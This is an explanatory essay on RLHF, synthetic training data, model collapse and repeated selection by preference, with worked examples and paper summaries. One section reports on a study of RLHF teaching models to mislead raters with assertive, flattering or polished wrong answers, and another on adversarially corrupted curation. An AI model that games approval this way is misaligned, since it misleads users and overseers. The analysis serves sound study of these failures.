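# Steering Models Trained on Synthetic Data with Human Preferences, and the Limits for Accuracy

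## How preference training works and where synthetic data enters it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. They then turn it into an assistant that answers questions in a stage called post-training, which includes RLHF. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used the same idea to train agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play. OpenAI brought the method to a wide public in 2022 with InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

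Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. In the early years of RLHF, people wrote the example answers and compared the outputs, but models now do a large share of both jobs. A developer may therefore use preferences to steer a model that learned most of its style, and some of its facts, from another model. Making such a model pleasant to use is a different problem from keeping it accurate.

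### From comparisons to a trained model

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model had already learned the answer in pretraining and produced George W. Bush, but it then ran on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

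The standard method starts with instruction tuning, which is more next-token prediction on questions paired with good answers. The developer then samples two or more responses from the model for each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a person marks the one they prefer. Asking a person about every response during the rest of training would cost too much, so the developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, r, for a prompt and response together.

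The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that response A beats response B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a three-point lead about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

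The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so no point on the scale corresponds to "true". If both responses are wrong, fitting still raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Each score also covers a whole response, so a false sentence in a well-liked paragraph gets the same credit as the true sentences around it.

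In the last step the model under training, known as the policy, answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy and π₀ for the model at the start of this step. The algorithm then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximize the score without constraint tends to produce responses that score well but read badly. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and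 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

### What the objective can and cannot reach

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability times the exponential of its score divided by β, rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging turns it into the negative of a KL divergence between π and the distribution on the right, plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is that distribution.

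Suppose someone asks whether boiling tap water removes lead. The correct answer is plain: no, and the lead left behind gets slightly more concentrated as water boils off. A smoother but wrong answer recommends a rolling boil for ten minutes, explains that heat breaks the metal's bonds with the water, and ends with a tip about letting the kettle cool. As invented numbers, say the starting model gives the correct answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, and the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher. The optimal policy then gives the wrong answer about 40% of the time when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, about 65% when β is 0.5, and above 99.9% when β is 0.1. The KL penalty limits this shift, but it doesn't measure accuracy. It pulls the policy back towards the starting model, including its errors.

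The formula also implies that training reweights answers the model can already produce, since an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its score. Real models rarely assign an exact zero, but an answer that starts at one in a million still needs a score about 14β higher than the alternatives to reach even odds with them. In practice, the algorithm learns only from responses the policy samples, and these may never include the rare correct one. This matters for a model trained on synthetic text because the teacher's writing largely determines which answers are probable at the start.

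People disagree about how much weight to put on this. Lambert defends a version of it, the "elicitation" view, which holds that post-training draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, but he limits it to lighter recipes. He rejects the stronger claim that alignment only teaches style, because base models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning learn to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. Both positions are consistent with the formula. A long derivation consists of small steps that are each fairly probable, and reweighting those steps can make the whole derivation likely even if the starting model would almost never have written it. Under the formula, however, a preference score cannot supply a fact of which the model has no trace.

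Developers can also use the same signal in simpler ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This does not change the model. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses, often chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. Lambert suggests running the same training on randomly chosen candidates as a control. If the reward-selected run does no better, the reward model is contributing nothing useful.

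Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Solving the closed form above for r gives β times the log of π/π₀, plus a term in Z(x). When this is substituted into Bradley-Terry, the Z(x) term cancels because only the difference between the two responses' rewards matters. The result is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. DPO widens the gap between the two, often by lowering the probability of both, with the rejected one falling faster. Where the lost probability goes is not well understood.

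### Where model-written data comes in

Synthetic data enters most visibly as responses. A stronger model, the teacher, answers a set of prompts, and the developer trains a student model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. These datasets have grown from around 10 million training tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to around 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning examples, according to Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples, mostly synthetic, while InstructGPT used some 10,000, mostly from people.

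Preference labels can also be synthetic. In AI feedback, a model reads two responses and picks the better one. Some recipes skip this comparison. According to Lambert, the chosen responses for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from one with 0.6 billion, so the label indicates which model wrote the response. The larger model's answers are surely better on average, but the procedure doesn't check whether a given answer is correct.

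Synthetic data also passes through a filter, which may be a person, a reward model, a judge model, or a program that runs the code or compares the answer with a key. Keeping the preferred samples and training the next model on them amounts to a form of RLHF, even if it isn't called that.

Training and evaluation still rely partly on people. According to Lambert, synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones for instruction tuning. For preference data, he says, academic studies find synthetic labels about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset. Benchmarks and their correct answers still come mostly from people.

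### Model collapse

When each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, errors and omissions can compound. The resulting loss of quality or diversity is called model collapse. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that this usually happens because a model's output over-represents common patterns and under-represents rare ones. The next model learns from this less varied data, and its own output is less varied still. In a loop with no real data, the mathematical limit is a model that assigns all its probability to one outcome.

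The term "model collapse" dates from 2023. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with the first formal account, which they demonstrated in OPT-125m, a very small language model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Alemohammad and colleagues described the same decline that year under the name "Model Autophagy Disorder". In 2024 Dohmatob and colleagues argued for a "strong" form, in which a tiny share of synthetic data is enough to stall improvement. Later papers disagree on the size of that share. *Context Collapse* gives 0.1% of the data, while *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives 1%.

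Much of the early work assumed that each generation's synthetic data replaced all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training sequences of small language models, from 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the original data. The extra volume of data does not explain the difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when they used purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size.

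They also prove that in linear models, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data. If the data accumulates instead, generation i contributes noise in proportion to 1/i², a series with a finite sum, so the error stays bounded. In image models trained on photographs of faces, however, error still rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

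GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the experiment, so the later models were protected by a fixed body of decent text that stayed in the mix, not by human authorship. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by theory. In its networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train only on synthetic data and remain sound if its sources are stable.

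At larger scale, the evidence is mixed but mostly reassuring. Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, a blend of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Invented textbook-style material did worse, and on its own it raised the loss noticeably. They studied only one generation, so their results don't show whether harm compounds over several. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) analyzes a toy model in which the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of the dataset drawn each round. This implies that total collapse is not a present threat at realistic dataset sizes, although rare material can vanish much sooner.

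Practitioners today roughly share Lambert's view that collapse is a danger of unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and that real data, varied teachers, deduplication and good filters largely avoid it. Xie and Hu are more pessimistic. They call collapse inevitable on purely synthetic data, generally irreversible, and possible even with a small synthetic share. The claim about purely synthetic data holds for closed loops, but the claim about small shares is hard to reconcile with what Kang and colleagues found for rephrased text. The practitioners' view looks better supported for the way developers actually train.

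Avoiding collapse by filtering synthetic data depends on the filter, though. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) warns that filtering synthetic samples by their agreement with a narrow local dataset discards valid but rare cases and speeds up the loss of diversity. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume a developer who controls the training loop, knows the generator or has labels, and that curation by preference works when the curation is reliable. Avoiding collapse also does not ensure accuracy. The language-model experiments above mostly measure how well a model predicts held-out text, which it can do well while repeating any falsehoods in that text.

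### Three rewards that are easy to confuse

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gives separate symbols to three quantities that can all be called "reward". R* is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer or a working program, and establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit. R^human is the approval that developers can realistically collect, usually from one person with limited time. R^train is the automatic score that training maximises, often the output of a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

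In the question about lead, R* gives the plain answer 1 and the smooth answer 0. Suppose raters who know no chemistry have three minutes to compare the two, and 73 in 100 choose the smooth answer because it gives a reason, a procedure and a reassuring close. R^human, which reflects these votes, then ranks the answers in the opposite order from R*. A reward model fitted to the votes scores the smooth answer one point higher, the same gap as in the worked case above, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to produce more answers like it. This can happen without any carelessness by the raters. The mistake, perhaps, is to treat their votes as a test of whether the chemistry is correct.

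The reward model can add its own errors. For example, it may have learned that longer answers tend to win, and so give a high score to a padded answer that even a hurried rater would have rejected. More comparisons help with this kind of error, but they don't narrow the gap between approval and correctness, because more votes from the same raters would only measure the 73% more precisely. Wen and colleagues attribute that gap to people's habits of relying on shortcuts, overlooking subtle mistakes, and approving flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long.

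Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace part of the confusion to where the mathematics came from. Reinforcement learning borrowed its tools from control theory, where an engineer can define success with a formula, such as one that minimises the energy spent on a manoeuvre. Human preferences have no such formula, and they drift over time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick therefore treat a reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values.

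How much the difference between R^human and R* matters depends on the task. Lambert compared short poems about an optimistic goldfish from two assistants. There is no answer key for the better poem, and the developer wants the one readers prefer. The same goes for the warmth of a reply or the length of a summary. One can still ask which readers, and how many, but R^human and R* are nearly the same for these tasks. They are separate for a historical date, a proof or a sorting routine, because the answer is right or wrong whether or not readers approve of it, and their approval is only a clue. A program can check some of these answers and supply a verifiable reward in place of the learned score. Most real questions are a mixture. A worried parent asking about lead in the water wants a kind tone and a true answer, but a rater comparing two replies judges both qualities with a single vote.

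## What repeated selection by preference converges to, in theory

When people judge tone and truth in a single vote, one comparison does limited damage, but the damage can compound if each round's winners become the next model's training data. Some image services already collect data this way. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB gathers the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what such a loop converges to.

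### The update rule and its link to RLHF

In their model, the generator at round t draws K independent samples, and a user picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. With two samples this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The next model trains only on the picks, and Ferbach and colleagues assume that it reproduces their distribution exactly. The probability of an output x then changes by a simple multiplication:

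p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · H(x)

H(x) = average of K·e^{r(x)} / (e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x₁)} + … + e^{r(x_{K−1})})

The average is over the K − 1 rival samples, so H(x) is K times the chance that x wins. An output becomes more likely when H(x) is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. Because the chance of winning cannot exceed 1, no output can become more than K times as likely in a single round, so small choice sets slow the process.

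As K grows, the law of large numbers turns the denominator into K times the average of e^r, and the rule becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r under p_t)

After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x)·e^{t·r(x)}. This is the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective with β = 1/t, so ten rounds of picking have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1. The match is surprising because nobody in the loop fits a reward model, and the developer never sees the rejected samples. A developer running RLHF chooses β, but in this loop β falls with every round of picking and training, which weakens the implicit KL penalty.

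The equivalence is exact only for unlimited K. It also needs exact retraining and a reward that stays the same from round to round.

### Reward rises until every output scores the same

For any K of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in each round. Writing r* for the highest reward the first model can produce,

average of e^r at round t+1 ≥ average of e^r at round t + ((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^r at round t) / e^{r*}

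The variance appears because selection depends on differences in reward. If all K candidates have the same reward, the pick is random and the distribution doesn't change. The average of e^r cannot exceed e^{r*}, so the total gain over all rounds is finite. The variance must therefore shrink to zero as the average rises to its maximum. The bound applies to e^r, which gives extra weight to high rewards. The average of r also rises, because H is larger for outputs with higher r, but not necessarily at the rate in the formula. This result requires a bounded reward and a first model that gives some probability to outputs with rewards arbitrarily close to r*.

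If the first model also gives positive probability to outputs that score exactly r*, the loop converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those outputs and rescaled to sum to one. Outputs that score even slightly below this maximum disappear in the limit. The relative proportions of the top-scoring outputs never change, because H depends on an output only through its reward. As in RLHF, an output with zero starting probability never appears.

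In this model, selection therefore causes the loss of diversity, even though every round of training is perfect. Ordinary model collapse instead builds up from errors in sampling and fitting.

### What happens to accuracy along the way

None of these results involves correctness. This example reuses the question of whether boiling removes lead from water, with new invented numbers. The first model gives a correct but plain answer 60% of the time, a correct and well-written one 10% of the time, and a wrong but well-written one 30% of the time. Users reward only the writing, so the plain answer has reward 0 and both well-written answers have reward 1. In the many-sample limit, each round multiplies the weight of the well-written answers by e, about 2.72, before rescaling.

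| Rounds | Correct, plain | Correct, well written | Wrong, well written | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 48% | 52% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 7% | 23% | 70% | 30% | 0.93 |
| Limit | 0% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 1.00 |

Accuracy falls even though the model improves in every round by the users' own standard. It converges to 25% because the starting model wrote one correct polished answer for every three wrong polished ones. When users have fewer answers to choose from, accuracy falls more slowly but to the same limit. If they choose between two at a time, it is about 62% after one round and 45% after three. If the starting model had never written a correct polished answer, the limit would be 0%.

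A one-line formula gives the change in accuracy in the many-sample case:

new accuracy = old accuracy + (covariance of correctness with e^r) / (average of e^r)

Accuracy rises in a round only if correct answers have a higher average e^r than wrong ones. In the first round of the example, that average is 1.25 for the correct answers and 2.72 for the wrong ones.

If users can detect the error slightly, so that the correct well-written answer scores 1.1 and the wrong one still scores 1, accuracy converges to 100%, but slowly. It first falls to about 35% after four rounds, because the loss of plain correct answers outweighs the small advantage of well-written correct ones. It passes 50% at around round 11 and returns to its original 70% only at around round 20. If the wrong well-written answer scores higher instead, accuracy converges to 0%. The limit therefore depends on which of the two well-written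 answers scores higher, if either does, and it is a poor predictor of accuracy after only a few rounds.

### Mixing in real data

Most training sets hold more than the last model's winners. Ferbach and colleagues therefore also study a mixture of reference data and curated synthetic data, in which λ is the amount of synthetic data per unit of reference data:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1/(1+λ)) · p_ref(x) + (λ/(1+λ)) · p_t(x) · H(x)

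Starting from the reference distribution, the average of e^r stays above its starting value in every later round, by at least

(λ/(1+λ)³) · ((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^r under p_ref) / e^{r*}

The model's drift from the reference is also limited. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), its KL divergence from the reference never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). The proof also shows that no output ever becomes more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as likely as it was in the reference data. The condition on λ means that curated synthetic data must make up less than 1/K of the training set, which is less than half for pairwise choices and less than a quarter when users choose among four pictures, as on Midjourney.

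If users in the lead example choose between pairs of answers, λ is 1/2, and the reference data has the same 60/10/30 split as the first model, no answer can more than double its initial share. Accuracy then settles at about 66% instead of falling to 25%.

Both theorems hold even if the "real" reference data is a stock of the first model's outputs, as it is in this example. The mixture keeps the model close to the reference data, including its errors, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. The RLHF equivalence needs unlimited K, but the λ permitted by the bound shrinks to zero as K grows, so the two results apply at opposite ends of the range of K.

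### The CIFAR-10 runs

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures. In each round, they generated 50,000 new pictures and kept 2,500 for retraining. They simulated the choices using a reward from an image classifier with 92.39% test accuracy instead of asking people to choose.

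When the reward was five times the classifier's probability that a picture shows an airplane, almost all the generated pictures showed airplanes within ten rounds. This is the predicted collapse for a reward that explicitly favours one class.

Another experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it found. The reward did not specify a class, but the class shares grew steadily more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Ferbach and colleagues also found that precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that look like real ones, went up. The overall distance between the generated and the real pictures grew much larger, which they attribute mostly to the skewed class shares. Someone checking individual pictures could therefore have seen an improvement while the collection as a whole got worse. Three independent runs gave similar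 curves.

When real pictures were mixed in at λ = 1/2, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. These runs support the theory about rewards and variety, but they apply to accuracy only by analogy because nothing in them corresponds to a false statement.

### When some of the picks are corrupt

The theory so far assumes that every pick reflects the same reward. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose instead that a rival company pays some users to pick badly. They find that the average genuine reward still rises if e^r under the corrupt users' reward correlates positively with e^r under the genuine one. Purely random picks, which have a correlation of zero, would only slow the increase. If the correlation is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise and may oscillate or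 drift away from its maximum. Adding real data does not restore the guarantee.

The condition has the same form as the accuracy formula above, and it can fail without anyone acting maliciously. If "genuine reward" means correctness, ordinary raters can create the negative correlation by approving of assertive or flattering mistakes.

### Several preferences at once

Collapse onto a single top score seems less inevitable when people have different preferences. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models selection in which each pick follows one reward with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the output splits between the region that nearly maximises the first reward and the region that nearly maximises the second, with the first region's share ending up near q.

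How close the long-run share is to q depends on leakage, κ, which measures how well each reward scores the other reward's favourites. If each reward scores the other's favourites lower than its own by the same gap Δ, κ is about e^(−Δ), and the long-run share lies between (q − κ)/(1 − κ) and q/(1 − κ). For q = 0.5, a gap of 3 points gives a range of 47% to 53%, while a gap of 1 point gives 21% to 79%, which is too wide to be very informative.

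The result depends mainly on two conditions. The regions must not overlap, and every output outside them must become less likely in every round, which Falahati and colleagues assume rather than derive. A good compromise can break the second condition. Suppose each specialist answer scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and a compromise scores 0.8 on both. When the specialists are equally common and users pick from many samples, the compromise becomes about 20% more common in the next round. Falahati and colleagues saw the corresponding effect in simulations with two clusters of points. The model kept both clusters when they were far apart, but collapsed toward a compromise when the distance between them was below about 2.

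The size of the choice set, K, also matters, because the main results are for large K. A rare output's share can grow at most K-fold under the reward that favours it, and that reward applies only a fraction q of the time. The output can therefore recover from a small share only if q·K is above 1. When people choose between pairs (K = 2), a preference that governs fewer than half the picks dies out, even if the two rewards have nothing in common.

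Their own CIFAR-10 results look more like this than like the ideal limit. Variety was measured by the entropy of the class shares, which has a maximum of 2.30. With rewards for two classes and q = 0.5, entropy ended at 1.10, compared with 0.03 for a single preference. Five equally weighted preferences raised it to 1.69. At q = 0.3, however, the minority preference had in effect vanished, with entropy at only 0.04 instead of the 0.61 that a 30/70 split would give.

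Falahati and colleagues also describe the limit as a fair bargain between the two groups, in John Nash's sense. They compare mixtures that give a share α to the first group's favourites and 1 − α to the second's. Each group's gain over its worst case is proportional to the share its favourites receive, so the weighted Nash product is proportional to α^q · (1 − α)^(1−q), which is largest at α = q. This is correct, but whoever runs the curation chooses q, so the solution only reproduces that choice.

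This theorem excludes the case that is useful for accuracy, in which one answer gets the top score on both rewards. If half the picks in the lead example follow the writing reward and the other half follow a reward of 1 for any correct answer, the correct, well-written answer gets the top score on both, and with many samples the loop converges to it completely. Varied preferences help keep outputs varied, but accuracy improves here because one of the rewards tests for it.

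### Several models that train on each other

Developers also train on text that other companies' models wrote. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* analyzes networks of models that train on each other's output and shows that they avoid collapse if their sources are stable, but its analysis does not include selection by preference.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, add preferences to a system of two models. They prove that the pair settles at a single stable point if both models use enough real data in every round. More curated data can lower the average reward at that point, although it raises the average reward at the stable point of a single model whose curation directly targets the reward.

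Suppose users curate a captioning model's outputs, and this curation raises the captions one unit on the quality users want but lowers them one unit on another trait, such as plainness. The captions train an image model, whose pictures then shape the next captions. If each unit of lost plainness lowers the desired quality by 1.5 units through the image model, the captions end up half a unit worse on that quality than they would have been without curation.

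Zhang and colleagues give an example with two coupled models and the same net loss of one half, but the numbers they chose make the system unstable. A full cycle of retraining multiplies errors in one direction by about −1.6, so the models would swing ever further apart and never reach the point at which Zhang and colleagues calculate the loss. The reversal does not depend on this instability, since the captioning loop above settles. Their simulation with 24-dimensional Gaussian models is better evidence. More curation of one model also raised the other's reward when the coupling was weak, but lowered it when the coupling was strong.

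The theory also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex and so has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks. It shows that the reversal is possible, but not how often it happens among real language models.

### Preferences that shift with exposure

People may also come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents users' taste as a list of weights on features of the output, and moves those weights a little toward the model's average output after every round. The paper cites experiments in which biased writing assistants changed users' opinions, but the form and speed of the drift are modelling choices.

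With a fixed reward, repeated selection converges to the output that scores best by the original standard. If users' preferences drift and the training data is purely synthetic, the process can settle on any possible output, so that the model produces only that output and users want nothing else. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". The result then depends on which output had an early advantage, and a popular error could persist as easily as a true answer.

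The proof guarantees lock-in only for an output that already makes up more than three quarters of the model's production and that users already favour. But in the experiments, a CIFAR-10 generator whose output was about 10% airplanes produced over 95% airplanes after 20 rounds when simulated users initially preferred airplanes. The same happened with cats when the users initially preferred cats.

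With enough reference data, the system settles at a single point, whatever preference it starts with. In the experiments, training sets with 90% real pictures kept the class shares close to equal. The theorem's condition is far stricter. For the sharpness of choice that Wei and colleagues used, it holds only if synthetic data makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. They acknowledge that their constants are worst cases, and the stability at 10% synthetic data is an experimental finding that the proof doesn't explain.

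The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep each of four classes above 8% of the output. A mix of half synthetic and half evenly spread real data kept none of them above that level. Reference data weighted toward those classes kept all four above it, even though only a third of the training set was real.

### How far this carries over to language models

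The assumption of exact retraining is the most clearly false. The theorems let the probability of each output change freely, but a language model answers all prompts with one set of weights. Training it on the polished answers selected for a question about lead also changes how it answers questions about medicine or law. This training could spread confident errors or a habit of careful explanation, and the theorems don't cover either effect.

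The assumption of unlimited sampling also fails in practice. In rejection sampling with 30 candidates, an answer with a 1% chance of being generated is missing from about three-quarters of the candidate sets, so it may drop out even where it would eventually win in theory.

Language models rarely assign any string a probability of exactly zero, so the requirement that the first model can produce the top-scoring output is nearly always met. The formal limit is therefore the highest-scoring string of any kind, which under a learned reward might be nonsense that the reward model overrates. A string with a starting probability of one in 10^100 and a one-point reward lead needs about 230 rounds to reach even odds with ordinary answers, so this limit matters little to a developer who runs three or four. With the same lead, an error that the model already makes 30% of the time would reach even odds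 in far fewer rounds.

Most of these objections don't affect the bound for mixed data, because its proof relies only on one of the K candidates being selected. But the bound's condition is hard to meet, because with ten candidates per prompt, curated synthetic data would have to stay below a tenth of the training set, and instruction datasets today are mostly synthetic.

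## How accurate the selector has to be

When models have written most of a training set, there is little real data to limit the next model's errors, so its accuracy depends heavily on the selector, the filter that decides which samples to keep. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) calculated how many mistakes a selector can make before training on its choices fails.

### The threshold

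In their setting, a generator labels a large set of examples, a selector discards some of them, and a new model trains only on the rest. Three numbers describe the process:

- p is the share of the generator's labels that are wrong.
- φ is the chance that the selector keeps a correct sample.
- ψ is the chance that it keeps a wrong one, also called its false positive rate.

With unlimited data, the result depends on whether p is above or below

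p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If p is below p*, the new model reaches 100% accuracy, meaning it always agrees with the best possible classifier. If p is above p*, the model learns the opposite of the correct labels, so its accuracy is 0%.

The formula reflects a majority vote among the labels that survive selection. Of all samples, a fraction (1 − p)φ are correct and kept, and a fraction pψ are wrong and kept. These fractions are equal when p = p*. When p is below p*, most of the kept labels are correct, and a simple classifier with unlimited data learns whatever most of its labels imply.

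| Selector | φ | ψ | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fairly good | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| None (keeps everything) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keeps wrong answers more often | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.46 |

With the fairly good selector, training can succeed even when the generator is wrong 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 labels, the selector keeps 270 of the 300 correct ones and 210 of the 700 wrong ones. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time, the selector keeps 180 correct labels and 240 wrong ones, and training fails. The last selector in the table is worse than no selector. If the generator is wrong 48% of the time, training without selection would produce a perfect model, but using this selector would produce one that is always wrong.

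The value of p* depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A selector that keeps 9% of correct samples and 3% of wrong ones also has a p* of 0.75, and discarding the other correct samples does no harm when data is unlimited.

### What the idealisations leave out

With unlimited data, even a slim majority of correct labels is enough to make the result certain. In simulations with finite data, Feng and colleagues found that results changed more gradually. Surprisingly, when the selector was tilted 15 degrees away from the true dividing line between two classes, training on about 10,000 selected samples worked better than training on more. Extra data reduces random error, but the model also learns the selector's mistakes more precisely.

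The theorem also assumes that the selector judges each sample independently. A preference comparison breaks this assumption, because choosing one answer means rejecting the other.

The use of binary labels is probably the simplification that matters most. With two labels, every error on an example gives the same wrong label. Wrong answers to an open question may differ from one another, so a correct date given only 30% of the time can still be the most common answer. A shared misconception is closer to the binary case because it leads to the same wrong answer repeatedly. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, also object that treating synthetic data as noisy labels ignores how a real generator's errors depend on the input.

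A language model may also reproduce the mixture of answers in its training data instead of always giving the majority answer. In the lead example, raters chose the smooth wrong answer 73% of the time, so ψ is 0.73 and both φ and p* are 0.27. If the generator gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, a classifier trained on the chosen answers would always be right, but a model that reproduced their mixture would be wrong 40% of the time, the same rate as under RLHF with β = 1. Another round of selection would then start from an error rate above the threshold p*.

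For this kind of model, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by φ/ψ. Accuracy improves whenever φ is greater than ψ, but one round may not raise it above 50%.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the threshold on a task with exact answers. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 200,000 5×5 symmetric matrices paired with their eigenvalues, five numbers that a standard program can compute. They counted an answer as correct if its total error was below 1% of the eigenvalues' total size.

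With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, the model was correct for 20.2% of the matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was correct for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate it gave the highest probability was correct for only 19.2%. The model could produce correct answers for many more matrices than it got right with greedy decoding, but its probabilities didn't identify those answers.

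They then trained new models on up to 10 million of the generator's greedy answers. Their filters kept every correct answer and let wrong ones through at a chosen rate, so φ was 1 and p* was 1/(1 + ψ). Without a filter, a model trained on 10 million answers, 50 times the size of the generator's original training set, was worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled accuracy.

The new models began to outperform the generator at a p* of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but greedy decoding was wrong about 80% of the time at this tolerance. A p* of 0.65 corresponds to a ψ of 0.54, so only about a third of the kept answers were correct. The model improved anyway, perhaps because the wrong eigenvalues varied instead of repeating one wrong label. The experiment therefore supports the claim that better selection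 gives better models, but not the exact threshold the theory predicts.

Selected data can also worsen a model that is already better than the data. At a looser 2% tolerance, a model trained from scratch on the best of 50 candidates reached 84%, compared with 67% for the generator. A model that started at 93% fell to 87% when fine-tuned on the same data.

Their other experiment used news summaries, which have no single correct answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, and then used it to summarise the whole collection. They scored each summary by Rouge-1, which measures its word overlap with the professional one, and compared these ways of choosing summaries for training:

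- **Oracle selection** kept the summaries with the highest Rouge-1 scores. At the strictest setting, which kept one eighth of them, the resulting model beat one trained on all the professional summaries.
- **Llama-3 selection** kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, under a fine-tuned Llama-3. This did about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2.
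- **Self-selection** kept the summaries with the lowest perplexity under Llama-2 itself. It produced a model better than the generator.

Feng and colleagues explain the Llama-3 result by correlation. In their linear theory, φ and ψ depend on how closely the selector and the generator each agree with the truth and with each other. Llama-2 wrote the summaries, which were less correlated with Llama-3. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favours samples that are easy to learn. Self-selection also draws on many articles the generator never saw in training, so it can add information through the choice of articles. In the eigenvalue task, the model could only choose among its own answers to a given matrix, and self-selection didn't help.

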